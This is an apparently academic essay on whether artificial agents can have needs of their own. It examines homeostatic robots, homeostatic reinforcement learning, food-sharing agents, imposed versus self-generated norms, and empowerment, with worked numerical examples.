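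As the inner variable, battery charge depends more closely on behaviour than moderate firing does. A robot that avoids every light can't keep its charge up, however its controller developed. The rule for changing the controller still doesn't refer to steering, but the settings that last are the ones that bring in energy.

The battery robot was a simulation, though, and its charge was a number that a program updated. When the charge leaves its limits, the robot's controller gets another random setting and the robot carries on, whereas the record described at the beginning disappeared when its store was empty. Under the equation above, the charge can't even run out, because the drain shrinks along with the charge and *E* only approaches zero. The robot falls short of what Di Paolo later called adaptivity, because it has no boundary of survival to stay clear of, only an energy range that sets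 off changes.

### Breeding a tighter link

Iizuka and Di Paolo kept the neural version and tried to strengthen the link through selection. Their 2007 robot has ten neurons and a separate pair of sensors for each of two kinds of light, A and B. Most of its internal workings are the same as before, but each neuron not directly connected to a sensor or motor has two permitted ranges of firing rate, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85. For half of these neurons, the lower range is assigned to light A and the upper to light B, and for the other half the assignment is reversed.

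The score multiplies a measure of how closely the robot approaches the correct light and how long it stays there by a measure of how well its neurons stay in the ranges assigned to that light. A neuron earns 1 point for each step in the correct range, none in the other light's range, and half a point anywhere else. Because the two measures are multiplied, a robot that steers perfectly to light A with its neurons in the ranges for B gets a poor score. During evolution, the robots sometimes met both lights at once, and the light they had to ignore blinked.

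Iizuka and Di Paolo then showed one successful robot 100 pairs of steady lights, with nothing to mark either light as correct. The robot approached light B about 25 times in a row, then light A for about 35 presentations, and switched lights only four times in the whole run. They also removed the light it was heading for, leaving only the other. For most removal times, the robot did not approach the remaining light, even though it had evolved to approach any single light that was present.

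Iizuka and Di Paolo describe this persistence as a minimal form of preference. It came partly from inside the robot and partly from where the lights appeared. In ordinary conditions, the robot switched between lights an average of 1.16 times per 100 presentations, but only 0.25 times when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to its body. Controllers that kept to the assigned ranges were hard to evolve, and they analysed only one in depth, so the study shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

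Another of their tests matters more for precariousness. They switched off the rule that changes the connections, once after 20 presentations and once after 50. Both times the robot kept going to the light it had been visiting, and its neurons mostly stayed within the corresponding ranges. The connections kept their last values, whereas the parts of a precarious system would have run down. The robot's inner order could therefore last without the mechanism that was supposed to maintain it, at least until something disturbed that order.

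The 2007 scoring rewarded stability during good behaviour but still didn't require instability during bad behaviour. Iizuka and Di Paolo added that requirement in 2008. Their new robot has eight neurons and four light sensors, and it starts each trial with random connections. Half its trials are in complete darkness. It scores in the light for staying close to the source with its neurons in range, and in the dark for having its neurons out of range.

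They also changed the neurons to make this easier. A firing rate is now in range whenever it is above a threshold γ, which can't be higher than 0.5. Without any input, a neuron settles at a resting level β. Leaving aside the effects of other neurons, if β is 0, the neuron fires at 0.5 in the dark, so it is already in range and nothing prompts a change. With β set to −5, its rate in the dark is about 0.007. That is below any threshold that isn't close to zero, so its incoming connections start to change. Signals from a nearby light can then bring the neuron back into range.

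Iizuka and Di Paolo ran evolution ten times with the negative resting level and the dark trials, ten times with neither, and ten times with the dark trials alone. After 4,000 generations, the two simpler versions had levelled off at scores of about 0.2 and 0.3, and the full version did clearly better, so the dark trials were not enough by themselves. In the simpler versions, the neurons stayed in range almost regardless of how the robot behaved, whereas in the full version they were more stable when the robot was more successful at reaching the lights.

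The researchers then swapped each diagonal pair of sensors and counted a robot as recovered if it approached at least ten lights in a row by the 300th light. All the best controllers from the full version recovered in a high proportion of trials. In one run, the researchers swapped the sensors at the 13th light and put them back at the 30th, and the robot adapted both times, which the original robots had not managed. The researchers also made the effective strength of each connection a sine function of its underlying value, so that it could keep varying instead of sticking at an extreme. *Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (Iizuka, Nakai and Yamamoto, 2015) later applied the approach to a robot with legs.

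So the 2008 robots largely overcame the practical problem, since a robot that loses the light now usually becomes unstable inside and starts to change. But it becomes unstable because the researchers rewarded instability in the dark. With suitable adjustments, they could presumably have rewarded stable neurons in the dark and unstable ones in the light, and bred robots that restore their inner stability by getting away from lamps. A bacterium's need for sugar can't be reversed so easily, because sugar supplies material and energy for the processes that need it, whereas light supplies nothing that the robots' neurons are made of or run on.

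Iizuka and Di Paolo wrote in 2007 that they had placed the two permitted ranges arbitrarily and that this severely limited the robot's autonomy. They suggested that a better robot would form such ranges through its own activity. *Need is All You Need* (2022), which adds homeostasis to a different kind of neural network, likewise describes the homeostatic features of these earlier robots as built "from the outside-in".

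### What Di Paolo claimed for the robots

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, compare the preference robot with an agent they built as a cautionary example. This second agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. A binary signal determines whether it catches circles and avoids diamonds or does the reverse, and the best agents succeed more than 85% of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then added a two-neuron oscillator that generates the signal inside the agent, partly in response to what its sensors detect. The agent now sometimes catches a circle and sometimes dodges it, and an observer might call it capricious.

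This agent sets its own goals only in a loose sense. Di Paolo and Iizuka reject the description because its oscillator could just as well sit in another room and send its signal by remote control. It is part of the agent only because the designers decided it was. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that autonomy depends on how a system is organised and can't be added as a component that issues instructions. In the preference robot, the choice between the lights comes out of the interaction between the connections, the firing rates and the robot's movements, rather than from any one component.

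Iizuka and Di Paolo thought this was a better approach, but when they ask whether the preference robot is an autonomous agent, they answer "Not yet." Its body, its sensors and the layout of its network are stable whatever it does, so Froese and Ziemke class even self-regulating robots of this type as non-precarious. Light matters to the robot's firing rates only because of how its ancestors were scored during evolution, whereas food and metabolism in an organism depend on each other much more closely. Iizuka and Di Paolo add that a natural preference involves some ability to appreciate the value of a choice, which their model does not capture.

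Di Paolo and Iizuka offer these robots as *models* of a phenomenon rather than *instantiations* of it. A model can leave out most of the phenomenon and still help to explain it, while an instantiation has to be a real case of it. Di Paolo did not say that any of the robots cared about light, charge or its own survival. A robot with swapped sensors can show how inner instability might lead to better behaviour even if nothing is good or bad for the robot.

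They thought the method might eventually lead to a robot that produced an identity of its own, which they expected to find in the combined activity of its network and its movements. Di Paolo has suggested that habits could sustain themselves at that level without a metabolism. They left open whether such an identity could exist in a system that does not physically build itself.

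## Does homeostatic reinforcement learning give an agent needs of its own?

In Di Paolo's simulated robot, a low battery triggers a random search but doesn't indicate which change would help. Reinforcement learning lets a programmer make more use of an inner variable by scoring each action according to its effect on that variable.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and about 3.5 when it is ten steps away.

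Reinforcement learning theory covers how to pursue rewards, but a programmer must decide what is rewarding. Theories of homeostasis, the regulation of bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar, explain why a hungry animal should eat but not how it learns the long series of actions that leads to food. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed the idea further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They credit Hugues Bersini with an earlier learning agent, from 1994, that lost reward whenever an internal variable left a preset range.

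### Drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin built on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, from the 1940s, that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce needs. They describe an agent's internal state as a list of levels, such as its energy and its water, and give each level an ideal value, or set point. The *drive* is a single number for how far the whole state is from its set points:

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

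Here hᵢ is the current level of variable *i* and hᵢ* is its set point. The exponents *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises as the levels move away from their set points. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent's only variable is energy, with a set point of 10, and *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. At level 4 the distance is 6 and the drive is 36. Three units of food raise the level to 7, where the drive is 9, so the meal is worth 27. The same meal eaten at level 7 takes the drive from 9 to 0 and is worth 9. At level 10 the meal overshoots the set point, raising the drive from 0 to 9, and is worth −9.

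The equations reproduce several habits of real animals when *n* > *m* > 1, as in this example, at least while the levels are below their set points. Larger meals are worth more, and any meal is worth more to a hungrier agent. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it.

A deficit in one need also makes meeting an unrelated need less valuable. If the agent has a second variable, water, with a set point of 10, the meal at energy level 4 is still worth 27 when water is at 10. The meal is worth about 14 when water is at 4, and about 6 when the agent has no water. The agent also avoids risk. At energy level 4, three guaranteed units of food are worth 27, but a coin toss between six units and nothing is worth only 18 on average.

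### Why later rewards must count for less

When reward is defined as the reduction in drive and isn't discounted, the total always equals the first drive minus the last, so an agent can nearly starve along the way and score just as well. Suppose one agent goes from level 4 to level 10 by eating three units of food twice. It receives rewards of 27 and 9, which total 36. A second agent also starts at level 4 but first lets its energy fall to 1, for a reward of −45. It then eats three units three times, receiving 45, 27 and 9. Its total is also 36, because the reward for climbing back to level 4 cancels the penalty for the drop.

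Discounting breaks the tie. With γ at 0.9, the first route is worth 35.1 and the second about 23.9, because the second agent takes a loss early and makes it up later. Keramati and Gutkin compare the problem to a one-hour walk from a drop-off point on a hill to a pick-up point, with the aim of keeping the total height over the walk low. If early heights count for more, the best plan is to go straight down and stay at the bottom for as long as possible.

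Their main result makes this exact:

sum of discounted rewards = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (sum of discounted drives)

D₀, the drive at the start, is 36. On the first route, the drive is 9 after the first meal and 0 after the second, so the formula gives 36 − 0.1 × 9, or 35.1. Because D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the route with the most reward also has the lowest discounted drive. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward and seeking physiological stability are the same objective.

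The proof holds only if γ is less than 1, and it compares only routes that end at the set point. The agent must also judge correctly, on average, what a meal will do to its internal state. This matters because animals respond to food and drink long before they digest them. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates reward from taste and other sensations, and that saccharin, which has no calories, appeals to animals because they overestimate its effect on their internal state.

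"Physiological stability" in this result means closeness to the set points, whatever their values. The proof doesn't depend on which levels would keep the agent alive.

The reward also includes no separate penalty for death. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) extends the calculation to runs of any length, wherever they end. Metoyer's formula implies that, if the program counts nothing after a run ends, stopping at a given drive earns exactly as much reward as continuing at that drive forever. By this measure, being switched off while starving is as bad as starving forever, but a well-fed agent at its set point loses nothing by being switched off and even avoids some future hunger.

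### What the agents learn to do

Animals often act before they have any deficit. For instance, animals that have learned to expect cold after a signal start to shiver at the signal. Hull's theory had trouble explaining this, since the early shivering pushes body temperature above normal and so increases the drive.

Keramati and Gutkin show why a reward-maximising agent would warm itself before the cold arrives, even though this first makes it too warm. If cold is about to lower its temperature by 4 degrees, the agent does best to warm itself by about 2 degrees beforehand, provided that the discount factor γ is just below 1. It is then 2 degrees too warm and later 2 degrees too cold. This is better than being 4 degrees too cold because, with squared distances, each 2-degree deviation gives a drive of 4, while a 4-degree deviation gives a drive of 16. If γ is exactly 1, every amount of shivering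 gives the same total reward, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin asked how an animal could learn to avoid lethal states without entering them. Each agent started 30 units from its set point, with no information about the effects of its actions, and moved one unit up or down per trial. Of 100,000 agents, none moved more than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 trials, and on average they converged on it. An agent moving at random tends to double back before it gets far, and after it tries a step away from the set point, it is less likely to repeat that step.

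That is a sensible way to learn, but it gives the agents no information about where the lethal limit is. If a deviation of 50 were fatal, at least one of these agents would have died.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review what later versions can do. Some of these agents learn from camera images and control many joints at once, and the method has worked in a physical robot. The agents have to move to reach food, so they learn to move their whole bodies as a by-product of regulating their internal state. If two internal variables affect each other, an agent may let one get worse for a while to restore both. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to fever, in which the body raises its temperature above normal for a while to fight an infection.

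### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents with needs of this kind would look after each other. Their simplest world is based on an experiment with capuchin monkeys, in which one monkey has food and another sits behind a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat the food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing to feed itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends for both agents if either stays low for ten steps in a row.

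Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, 20 times each. In the first, its drive depended only on its own energy. In the second, which they call cognitive empathy, it could also observe the Partner's energy. In the third, called affective empathy, it could not observe the Partner's energy, but the program added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. The fourth condition combined the second and third.

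Only the Possessors whose drive included the Partner's drive learned to keep both agents alive. Those that could only observe the Partner's hunger let the Partner starve, much like those that received no information about its hunger.

Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. Without coupling, a well-fed Possessor that passes the food gains nothing and runs a 10% risk of losing 2.94. With coupling, feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Possessor's own drive by half that amount, about 1.47, against an expected loss of about 0.29. Seeing that the Partner is hungry doesn't change this calculation, although it helps a coupled Possessor choose the right moment.

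The uncoupled Possessors did not feed the Partner, even though its starvation would end the run for them too. This makes sense if a well-fed agent loses nothing when a run ends.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the Partner. In the other, both agents moved around a two-dimensional field and could rescue each other.

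They also let the Possessor estimate the Partner's energy from an outward "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the energy level. The Possessor learned to interpret it by practising on its own. In the five-position world, pairs in which the Possessor only observed the Partner lasted about 300 to 370 steps. An unfed Partner starting at the set point would starve after about 333. Coupled pairs in which the Possessor had learned to read expressions lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average.

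Coupled pairs still lasted between about 1,100 and 1,600 steps when the Possessor's estimates came from an untrained network. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and cannot fully explain it. Survival times varied widely, and an untrained network brought no such benefit in the simplest world. Coupling reliably produced sharing only when the drive it added reflected the Partner's actual hunger.

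The experiment also shows how easily a programmer can create a need. The coupled and uncoupled Possessors have the same body, use energy at the same rate and get the same benefit from food. One term in an equation gives the coupled Possessor a need for another agent's welfare.

### Are these the agent's own needs?

The best argument that these needs are the agent's own is that the value of a meal depends on the agent's energy level. Food would be worth the same to a full agent as to a starving one if a programmer awarded one point per food item. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the same three units are worth 27, 9 or −9 depending on how much energy the agent has, and nobody has to score each meal. Yoshida and colleagues say that agents can therefore learn to meet several needs "without relying on an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". Enactivists also say that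 sugar's value lies in its relation to the bacterium, so this looks like a step towards their view.

But a relation of this kind is easy to find, even in a heated house. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the boiler can warm the house by 3 degrees in an hour, then by the same equations an hour of heating is worth 27 when the house is at 14 degrees and 9 when it is at 17. One internal quantity explains why the same heat matters more in a colder house, but few people would say that the house needs to be warm for its own sake.

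The weakness is in the set point. If the agent's set point changes from 10 to 0 and everything else stays the same, the drive at level 4 is 16. Three units of food raise the level to 7 and the drive to 49, so the reward for the meal changes from 27 to −33. The agent will learn to avoid food as efficiently as it previously learned to find it. Keramati and Gutkin's result will still hold, but "stability" will mean an energy level close to 0. If the program also deletes the agent at 0, as it deletes the record with 20 units, the agent will earn reward until it is deleted.

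A related difficulty arises in Keramati and Gutkin's own model of overeating. They add a fixed bonus, *T*, to the reward for especially tasty food, which makes the simulated eaters settle at an energy level above their set point. With squared distances, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where *K* is the size of the meal.

Suppose the bonus is 12 and each meal adds three units. An agent with a set point of 10 then earns 27 + 12 = 39 for a meal at level 4. An agent with a set point of 12 and no bonus earns 64 − 25 = 39. The two agents' rewards are also equal at every other level. We could describe either agent as needing 10 units and having a taste for sweets, or as needing 12. If the need were a further fact about the agent, one of these descriptions would be wrong, but we couldn't tell which from its rewards or behaviour.

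Animals don't choose their set points either, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the set points and exponents as free parameters that evolution determines. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) object that explaining the reward by the set point, and the set point by evolution, is incomplete because evolution requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. They think the explanation has to end with such self-maintaining systems. They call an agent's standards "borrowed, not generated" when an engineer supplies its reward function.

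An animal's set point can be wrong in a way that the one-variable agent's can't. A mutant animal whose brain defended a blood sugar level of zero would die, because its cells run on sugar regardless of which level its brain defends, so its set point would be a mistake. In the one-variable agent, only the reward depends on the energy level, so nothing else in the program could make a set point of 0 a mistake.

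The drive equation also doesn't include lethal limits. Hamidi and Deacon point out that a drive is more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to maximise, because bodily variables have such limits. In the two-variable example, suppose that a shortfall of 7 in either energy or water is fatal. A shortfall of 6 in both gives a drive of about 50.9, while a shortfall of 7.1 in energy alone gives about 50.4. Since a lower drive is better, the fatal state counts as slightly better than the survivable one. A programmer can choose steeper exponents or add a separate rule for death, but would have to know the limits first.

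An experiment by Metoyer shows what can happen when a need is only a number. In a small grid world, agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They received a reward for finishing and also had three needs that grew over time, which they could relieve by seeing new views, grasping an object and opening a door. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

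Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the count fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

An agent that never finished could earn a reward of at most 0.75, while the best routes to the goal earned at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked, so the reward did not favour giving up. The agents had not become skilled at resetting their needs either. Most of their actions were close to random, and in some settings they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 agents tested with it to learn the task.

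The fact that the resets worked matters more to the question of whose needs these are. The agents' needs stayed low throughout, and once the numbers were at zero, no unmet need remained in the program. A drug that suppresses an animal's hunger leaves the animal starving, whereas setting the signal to zero in Metoyer's agents is the same as meeting the need.

### Evaluation from inside, standards from outside

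In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the agent itself. This distinction fits these results. A control system such as a thermostat can track how far it is from its target at each moment, and a reinforcement learner can also judge whether a whole course of action was good, given what it led to. But in both cases, Rafiee and Sutton say, someone else specifies the criterion, as a target state or a reward function.

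Homeostatic reinforcement learning combines the thermostat's target with the learner's ability to account for later consequences, so it does well on the first question. On the second, the designer no longer sets a reward for each outcome but still chooses a set point and two exponents. Rafiee and Sutton consider reinforcement learning closer to enactivism than most of AI is, but they conclude that no existing method gives an agent standards that arise from its own organisation. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and mention battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates for what it would maintain.

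Designers usually have to decide how much the needs count as well, because they want the agent to do some other job. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of AI systems that monitor their own internal state, gives a typical formula:

reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The cost grows as internal variables leave their permitted ranges, and λ sets its weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent task success from offsetting the agent's internal collapse, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 0.5 and the cost is 36, the weighted cost is 18, and a task reward of 20 outweighs it. Such an agent would give up its survival for a large enough task reward, as Toda's fungus eater would for enough ore. Candia-Rivera doesn't claim that these methods make an agent care, and describes current embodied AI as acting "without genuine concern".

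### The vulnerable body

Yoshida and Man have an answer to the charge that the set point is arbitrary. They say that homeostatic parameters are fundamental to an agent's viability and functioning, because the agent has a *vulnerable* body. By this they mean that its internal state affects its ability to regulate that same state, so that it gets harder for an agent to look after itself as it falls apart. (Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had earlier looked to soft robotics for physical bodies of this kind.)

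Their definition describes something the language-model agents lacked, since running low on energy did not impair them. In a vulnerable body, low energy would weaken the agent even if the agent misread its level or its reward function ignored it, so a false reading would no longer satisfy the need.

Yoshida and Man's worlds meet this definition to different degrees. In the food-sharing world, a Possessor with low energy can eat just as well as one with high energy. In the five-position world, energy has no effect on movement until it leaves the permitted range and the run ends. The two-dimensional field is the only one where low energy impairs an agent before the run ends. The set point there is 0, and an agent loses 0.001 units of energy per step. It can't move while its energy is below −0.7, and the run ends if its energy falls below −1.

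An agent that begins at the set point and finds no food can therefore move for about 700 steps. For the next 300 steps, it is helpless unless its partner brings food. One meal adds 0.1 units, enough to move for roughly another 100 steps. Random accidents also occasionally drop agents to −0.7, so even a well-fed agent can suddenly depend on its partner.

This loop adds a fact about the body that can show a set point to be wrong, which the one-variable agent lacked. Suppose a programmer moved the set point in the field to −0.9. By the reward equation, −0.9 would now be the ideal level, but the agent couldn't maintain it. At that level it couldn't move to get food, and without help its energy would fall to −1 in about 100 steps. Some set points are therefore better than others for an agent with this body, and choosing −0.9 would be a mistake.

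The vulnerability is still slight compared with an animal's. An agent at −0.69 moves as well as one at 0, and low energy never damages the network that does the learning. The programmers also chose the −0.7 cutoff and could let the agent move at −0.8 by changing one number, whereas an animal's muscles need fuel to contract regardless of its appetite.

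## Does it matter that a designer decided what counts as dying?

Yoshida and Man chose the energy level at which their agents stop moving and the level at which a run ends, and they could have chosen others. Enactivists object that an agent that crosses a limit set by a programmer has failed only by the programmer's standard. Such a limit is an *imposed norm*, a standard of good and bad that comes from outside the system. A *self-generated norm* would follow from how the system keeps itself in existence. The objection also applies to the record that disappears at 0 units, the set points of homeostatic reinforcement learning and the permitted firing rates of Di Paolo's robots.

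### A robot on a table

The argument arose over a much simpler, hypothetical robot that must keep moving around on a table without falling off the edge. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart used this example in 2004, when they proposed that a system is cognitive if and only if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a *viability constraint*, the limits it must respect to continue. They deliberately left "viability constraint" vague so that the definition could extend to non-living things. The robot doesn't produce its own parts, but by their definition it is cognitive as long as it keeps moving and stays on the table, so they concluded that cognition does not require autopoiesis.

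Froese and Ziemke replied by adding an arbitrary third condition, that the robot must stay on one half of the table. A robot that wanders over the whole surface then counts as cognitive only while it is on the correct half. Crossing the middle matters to the experimenter who made the rule but not to the robot, and Froese and Ziemke think this would still be true if the experimenter built the rule into the robot.

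This argument is convincing about the line but less convincing about the edge. A real robot may break if it drives off a table, whatever anyone has decided, but it won't break by crossing a line. That difference largely disappears in a simulation. A programmer who writes "if *x* is greater than 100, delete the robot" could just as easily write 50, which would move the edge to the middle of the table.

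A designer's rule about what counts as dying can still be useful in a model. Froese and Ziemke discuss an argument by Randall Beer, who studies simulated agents, that researchers interested in behaviour may leave out an animal's chemistry. An animal behaves only while it is alive, so Beer thinks a model of behaviour can take its being alive for granted and represent everything that might kill it as a *terminal state*, from which the agent can take no further action. But enactivists think an animal's norms come from the work of staying alive, which such a model leaves out.

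### Two principles and six types of system

Froese and Ziemke turn the objection into two design principles. A system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description", which corresponds to constitutive autonomy. It must also actively regulate its sensing and acting in relation to a viability constraint, which corresponds to adaptivity.

A system can satisfy the second principle with a limit set by a designer or an evolutionary algorithm, and Froese and Ziemke think such systems are worth building to study regulation on its own. But a system that makes sense of its world has to satisfy both principles, and its limit has to come from the identity it generates.

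Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI because it seems to rule out the two most popular ways of making an autonomous robot. An engineer who specifies the robot's parts also specifies its identity. Artificial evolution can't begin without individuals to score and copy, so someone still has to decide roughly what an individual is. Froese and Ziemke want designers to set up an environment in which an agent forms by itself.

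They also sort artificial systems into Type I, which exist whatever they do, and Type II, which exist only by continually producing themselves.

| Type | Relation to its surroundings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | Hardly interacts | Expert systems, which answer questions in a narrow field |
| Ib | Senses and acts in a continuous loop | Rodney Brooks's mobile robots |
| Ic | Also regulates how it senses and acts | Di Paolo's robots |
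| IIa | Produces itself but hardly interacts | Bourgine and Stewart's mathematical model of a cell |
| IIb | Produces itself, senses and acts | A simulated cell that moves towards its raw material |
| IIc | Produces itself and regulates how it senses and acts | None as of 2009 |

Di Paolo's robots count as Type Ic because they change their own controllers when an inner variable leaves its range. They are not precarious, because a robot remains the same robot when it is switched off or runs out of power. The range is also set from outside the robot. Froese and Ziemke accept that better methods can tighten the link between stable neurons and good steering, as Iizuka and Di Paolo had begun to do, but they think the link will always be partly arbitrary in a Type I system.

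The examples of Types IIa and IIb are also computer models, so Di Paolo's robots fall outside Type II for some reason other than being simulated. Froese and Ziemke treat the cells as models and report that enactivists disagree about whether a model of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing.

### Organisms did not choose their needs either

Natural selection gave bacteria their need for sugar, much as a programmer gives a simulated agent its needs. If a norm is imposed whenever it originates outside the individual, then every norm in nature is imposed, and an outside origin doesn't distinguish simulated agents from bacteria.

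Enactivists answer that a norm has to be explained by how a system works now, not by its history. Suppose a chemist assembled an exact copy of a living bacterium. The copy would have no ancestors and no history of selection, but it would still run down without sugar, for the same chemical reasons as the original. Its chemistry explains why it needs sugar, even though evolution explains why bacteria with that chemistry exist. Froese and Ziemke also cite Evan Thompson's point that natural selection presupposes organised individuals that can reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon later made the same point.

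Froese and Ziemke also make a weaker argument against the evolutionary account. They say that if natural selection fully explained why we act, we would not act for genuine reasons, and so could have no rational grounds for accepting the account. But a belief can have both an evolutionary cause and a good reason. Evolution may well have given us our ability to count, but we still have good reason to believe that seven and five make twelve.

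The copied bacterium also shows that having a designer is not in itself the problem. The chemist decided where every molecule went, yet the copy's need for sugar is as much its own as any bacterium's. And if a scratch appeared on the table by accident, without a designer, crossing it would still not be a failure by the robot's own standard.

A better test is whether someone could change the limit without changing the system. A programmer can raise the limit for deleting the record from 0 to 5 without altering the record. Storing the limit inside the record would help very little, because nothing else in the record would have to change with it. But a biologist would have to change a bacterium to change how little sugar it can survive on in the same surroundings. PolyWorld's organisms also fail this test, although they descend from a long line of survivors, because Yaeger could have set the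 fatal energy level a little higher without altering any organism.

If this is the right test, Froese and Ziemke go too far when they demand that the designer have no direct influence on the agent. They themselves say that the definition of autopoiesis identifies living things by what kind of system they are, not by where they came from. Keeping the designer at a distance may be good practical advice for building a self-producing system, but by their own definition it can't be part of what makes a norm the system's own.

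### Whose meaning is the bacterium's?

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, deny that the bacterium has an advantage over the program. A bacterium swims towards sugar because physical forces act on its molecules, and a program does what its instructions and inputs determine, so in their view both merely follow rules. Critics of AI often say that a program's behaviour has meaning only for the person watching it, and Botelho and colleagues think this is equally true of the bacterium. They add that no organism entirely makes itself, since it does not create the electrical and gravitational forces that drive it.

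They look for the source of a system's concerns in how it interprets itself. On their account, an event has meaning for a system if it affects the system's goals and the system recognises this. The system need not really have goals, as long as it sees itself as having them. They wrote algorithms for an agent that starts with no notion of goals. It observes its own actions and infers from them what it seems to be aiming at, what each action requires and changes, and which steps have to come first.

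Botelho and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary car-factory robot programmed to weld panels onto doors and fit the doors to cars. By observing itself, the robot infers that its goal is finished cars with welded doors and that it must weld each door before fitting it. It then counts a broken welding station as bad and a damaged engine as unimportant. They call such meanings "cold" because the robot has information about what matters to its goals but no feelings about it, and they do not claim to have produced felt concerns.

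The robot infers its goals from behaviour that someone else programmed. If the factory had programmed it to pull doors off cars, the same algorithms would lead it to conclude that it was aiming at cars without doors. Working out what an imposed norm is doesn't make that norm self-generated. Botelho had earlier helped to design a program that grew all its parts from a starting "zygote", and Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that critics could still object to the zygote because a programmer had written it.

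Their argument about the bacterium also sets too high a standard for having stakes, since drought is bad for an oak even though the oak recognises nothing. Botelho and colleagues report that Thompson and Froese themselves distinguish a bacterium's sense-making from a conscious being's first-person perspective.

The point about physical forces is more useful because it suggests a defence of the record. Organisms don't make the laws of nature that kill them, so perhaps the rule that deletes the record at 0 is a law of nature in the record's world. But the laws of chemistry aren't specifically about bacteria. A bacterium dies because its membrane gives way under general laws that apply to its molecules. The deletion rule, by contrast, applies to the record as a whole and specifies when it ends. A simulated death would be more like a natural one if the program had rules only for the parts, and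 the end of the whole followed from those rules.

Botelho and colleagues expose a weak point in the enactivist position. To say that sugar is good for the bacterium, we must first pick out the bacterium as the thing whose continuation counts. Froese and Ziemke included the words "at some level of description" in their first principle because the same system can look autonomous under one description and not under another. If an observer's choice of description helps determine what the individual is, it may also help determine what is good for that individual. Enactivists can reply that a good description only reveals which processes really depend on one another. That seems right, but they should then also take seriously any such dependence among the processes of a program.

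### Empowerment

In 2016 Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, proposed a value for agents that does not require anyone to specify what is good or where death lies. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had introduced in 2005, measures how much influence an agent's actions could have on what it will sense next. In a situation *s*, it is

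E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

S′ is the agent's next sensor reading and A is its action. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the information the action carries about the reading. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions, so it measures the agent's potential influence on the reading, whatever the agent actually does.

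When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can stay put or move in any of four directions. In the open, it has five possible results and an empowerment of about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail, which leaves three results and about 1.6 bits. If walls surround it, every action has the same result and its empowerment is 0. Its empowerment would also be 0 if its sensor picked up only static, because the readings would vary but knowing the action would not make them any easier to predict.

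Death also reduces empowerment to 0. If the record has 1 unit left and no food is within reach, every action leads to deletion. A programmer can make empowerment fall sooner by treating a sequence of, say, ten moves as one action. A hungry agent then has more possible futures near food than far from it, so an agent that maximises empowerment will tend to approach food even without a reward for eating or a penalty for dying. Guckelsberger and Salge report that such agents sustained themselves in an earlier simulation where energy was scarce.

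They treat zero empowerment as the boundary of viability, because an agent with no influence on its world can't recover by its own efforts. A robot switched off with a full battery has crossed this boundary, but a limit based on energy would miss it. They also point out that an agent which preserves its empowerment preserves its ability to keep doing so, and they compare this with autopoiesis, in which a system keeps its own organisation constant.

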